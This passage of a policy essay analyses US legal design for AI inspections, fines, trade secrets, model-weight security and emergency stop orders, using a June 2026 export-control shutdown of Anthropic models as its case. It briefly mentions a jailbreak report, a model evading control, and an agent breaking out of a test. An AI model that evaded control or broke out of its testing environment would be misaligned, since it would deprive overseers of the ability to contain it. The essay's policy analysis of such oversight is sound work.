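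Limits on AI inspections could follow mining law. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld warrantless mine inspections partly because Congress had fixed how often inspectors must come, and because inspectors who were turned away had to go to court rather than force entry. An AI law could require a judge to hear objections within three days, make the company preserve the disputed records in the meantime, and suspend the daily fine unless the objection was frivolous. Lawmakers could also make inspection a condition of a licence, as it is for nuclear plants. This condition would suit the MONITOR Act better than an auditing law that requires no licence to release a model.

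### Fines and juries

The Securities and Exchange Commission accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of fraud, tried the case before its own administrative judge, and fined him and his firm $300,000. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024) the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had a right to a jury. The Seventh Amendment preserves juries for old kinds of lawsuits, such as fraud, when the government seeks money as punishment. The Court held that a 1977 decision, which had let the workplace safety agency impose its own fines for breaking technical rules, did not control the case.

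An AI company that lied in a transparency report would have a good claim to a jury trial, but one that missed a testing deadline would have a weaker claim because that duty comes entirely from the new statute. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the problem by requiring the attorney general or a state attorney general to sue for penalties in court, though a contested case can take years. Jarkesy does not require a jury before officials order a company to stop doing something dangerous. A stop order would therefore be the government's fast remedy, and the limits on it matter more than the limits on fines.

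### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Inspectors would learn trade secrets, such as how a developer trained its latest model. In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it reveals data it had promised to keep secret. But companies had no such claim for data they submitted after Congress had set out what officials could disclose. An AI law should therefore state from the start what inspectors may publish.

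The July FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives would give companies' confidential information some protection. Licensed auditors' reports and supporting materials would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which normally lets anyone request government records. A company could stop the firm doing its annual compliance audit from taking notes or removing documents, but it could impose only "narrowly tailored" restrictions on a licensed auditor, who needs more freedom to judge whether the safeguards work. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule on a disputed redaction.

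Federal employees who reveal a company's secrets can go to prison for up to a year. The law does not cover private auditors, but Congress could extend it to them.

Theft of a model's weights would be worse, because a thief could remove the safeguards. A 2024 RAND report on securing weights described 38 ways to attack them and recommended cutting the number of people with access. If each person who can copy Heron's weights has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of stealing them or letting a spy in, the yearly chance of a theft is about 5% with 50 such employees. Adding 20 inspectors with the same access raises it to about 7%.

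Most inspectors don't need access to a model's weights. They can run tests on the developer's own computers and take away only the results. If the company limited what left the test system to one gigabyte a day, smuggling out a two-terabyte model would take more than five years. Inspectors who study a model's internal workings need to read the weights, but they can do that on the same machines without being able to copy them.

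Keeping the weights at the company would also avoid creating a second target for hackers at CAISI, whose parent department was among the victims of the Chinese breach of Microsoft's email service.

Keeping inspectors' work secret can conflict with security. The European Commission, for example, can switch off logging of its testers, but the company would then lack the records it needs to catch a tester stealing files. A third party could hold the logs under seal and open them only if a theft is suspected.

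### The June 2026 shutdown

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for the general public. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the action as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so blocking overseas customers probably would not have been enough to comply. Anthropic halted all access. The government lifted the controls on June 30 and customers regained access on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

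Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the order apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It called the decision arbitrary because officials had used no formal test or agreed threshold. It also said it was hard to tell whether safety was the motive, because the Pentagon had banned Anthropic in February and the company's relations with the administration were already poor.

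Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. That counts against the idea that officials were only punishing Anthropic, and *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) took the request as a sign of a policy for the whole industry. But a general policy can still be abused. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato fears that this or a later administration could punish a company for a model it considers "too woke".

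Little in the law would stop the government from using export controls this way. Congress authorized export controls by statute, unlike the licensing system that Just Security expected courts to block. It also exempted export control decisions from the ordinary rules that let companies challenge agencies in court. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but proving a political motive is hard when the government gives no reasons.

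The testing framework remains secret. In an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including who has access to the framework and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer that let UK AISI test its model could be breaking a rule it has not seen. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Officials have a good reason to hide test questions, which developers could train on, but they have no good reason to hide who decides or how a company can object.

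The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, concludes that Congress should not build a "regulatory choke point" because every later administration would inherit it. It prefers voluntary testing by CAISI. The institute is right about how power spreads, but events in June showed that the choke point already exists. If Congress does nothing, presidents keep a power with no threshold, no deadline and almost no appeal. A statute could remove some of that power.

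The First Amendment may also require limits. Courts have not decided whether a model's weights count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. The classic protections come from Freedman v. Maryland (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. These rules would also have helped Anthropic in June, whether or not its models are speech.

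### Three versions of a stop order

The three main proposals, none of which is law, would all give the Commerce Department a role in stopping a model, but they differ over who makes the decision. A fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to Homeland Security, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

| | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
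|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | Discussion draft, House | Introduced in House, since revised | Private draft shown to lawmakers |
| Who can stop a model | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Threshold | Unacceptable danger to block a release; "serious and immediate danger" for an emergency order | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Similar figures, but only from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control |
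| Review | Sponsors promise "due process" | Hearing within the department first; court after a final order | The judge decides before the model stops |

The SAFE AI Act's threshold is the lowest. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office gave no figures and no appeal procedure when it announced the emergency power. Unless the final text said otherwise, a company could challenge an order in federal court under general administrative law. The looser wording would let the Secretary act on a warning sign, such as an agent that broke out of a test and did little damage. It would also make it easier to present a political decision as a safety decision.

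The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended Heron on July 1, the order would be provisional. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It could ask for a hearing within 10 days and see the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would end by August 15. To keep Heron off the market after that, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings. That order would last 90 days and could be renewed.

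A company that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The Secretary would have to tell Congress about every order within three days.

But a court could not review the merits of a provisional order until a final one followed. If the Secretary repeated June's 19-day shutdown under this bill and then lifted the order, no judge would rule on whether the danger had been real unless the company brought a constitutional claim. The Secretary would also appoint the officer who ran the hearing, and the department would publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. A final order would need a technical assessment only if the Secretary had already published methods for making one, which would give the Secretary a reason not to publish any.

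The bill would bar everyone else in the federal government, including the president, from restricting a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This is its best protection against a repeat of what happened in June. But an administration could use export controls again by giving a different reason, such as keeping a useful technology from foreigners.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could only ask a judge to act, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Bullock, who thought the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, conceded that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit the shutdown power if they did not trust the executive branch. After June, Anthropic clearly had reason for that distrust, as well as an interest in being hard to stop.

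In comments collected by thezvi, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the draft set an "absurdly high bar". Officials would have to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. The draft also appeared to stop states from enforcing their own orders to suspend a model. The law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident the leading labs had disclosed came near $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Officials would therefore have to persuade a judge that a small incident was a sign of a much larger one to come. The outline Anthropic's chief executive published in November would set a lower bar.

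### Choosing the threshold and the judge

A rule that sets only a minimum number of deaths leaves open how likely they must be. Pausing Heron for 30 days would postpone about $165 million of sales. That delay is justified if it removes more than about a one-in-six chance of a disaster costing $1 billion. If the disaster would kill a million people, with each death valued at $10 million, removing a one-in-60,000 chance would be enough. Requiring "imminent" harm would push officials and judges to demand strong evidence in both cases. A better threshold would require less certainty as the possible harm grew, though officials would then have to defend estimates of very small probabilities.

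American safety law uses both of the main checks on the power to stop dangerous work, court approval beforehand and appeal afterward. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger must ask a federal judge to stop the work. A mine inspector can order the miners out at once, and the operator can then appeal to an independent commission. Mines can kill many people within minutes, and an AI agent attacking a hospital network would also leave little time to go to court first.

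Judges can act within hours, however. A federal judge can issue a temporary order lasting up to 14 days without first hearing the other side. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Commerce Secretary stop a model immediately but ending the order after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Officials could still act in an emergency, and an order like June's would have reached a judge before it ended. The judge would need access to the evidence, including any classified material, and technical advisers whom neither side paid.

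The government's file on the June shutdown would be the best evidence of how much to trust officials with this power. It should show what Amazon reported, who made the decision, and what changed before June 30. If Anthropic fixed a dangerous flaw in those 18 days, the shutdown served its purpose and the main fault was secrecy. If the models returned unchanged, officials either acted on weak evidence or had another motive, and the case for putting a judge in charge becomes much stronger. The new Congress could subpoena the file.

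A rehearsal could compare how quickly and how well Commerce officials and federal judges decide whether to stop a model. Organisers would give both groups the same 20 invented emergencies, some real dangers and some false alarms, and time their decisions. If the judges took two days longer but stopped far fewer harmless models, Congress would have to decide how much damage an AI system could do in two days. If both groups did equally well, the judges' independence would be a good reason to prefer them.

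Only the courts can settle how far an inspector may go without a warrant. Congress could get an early answer by providing for fast court review in the statute, as it did in the 2024 law forcing the sale of TikTok. The Supreme Court ruled on that law less than nine months after it passed. If an AI inspection law delayed its main duties for 18 months, it could go through the same process before inspections began.
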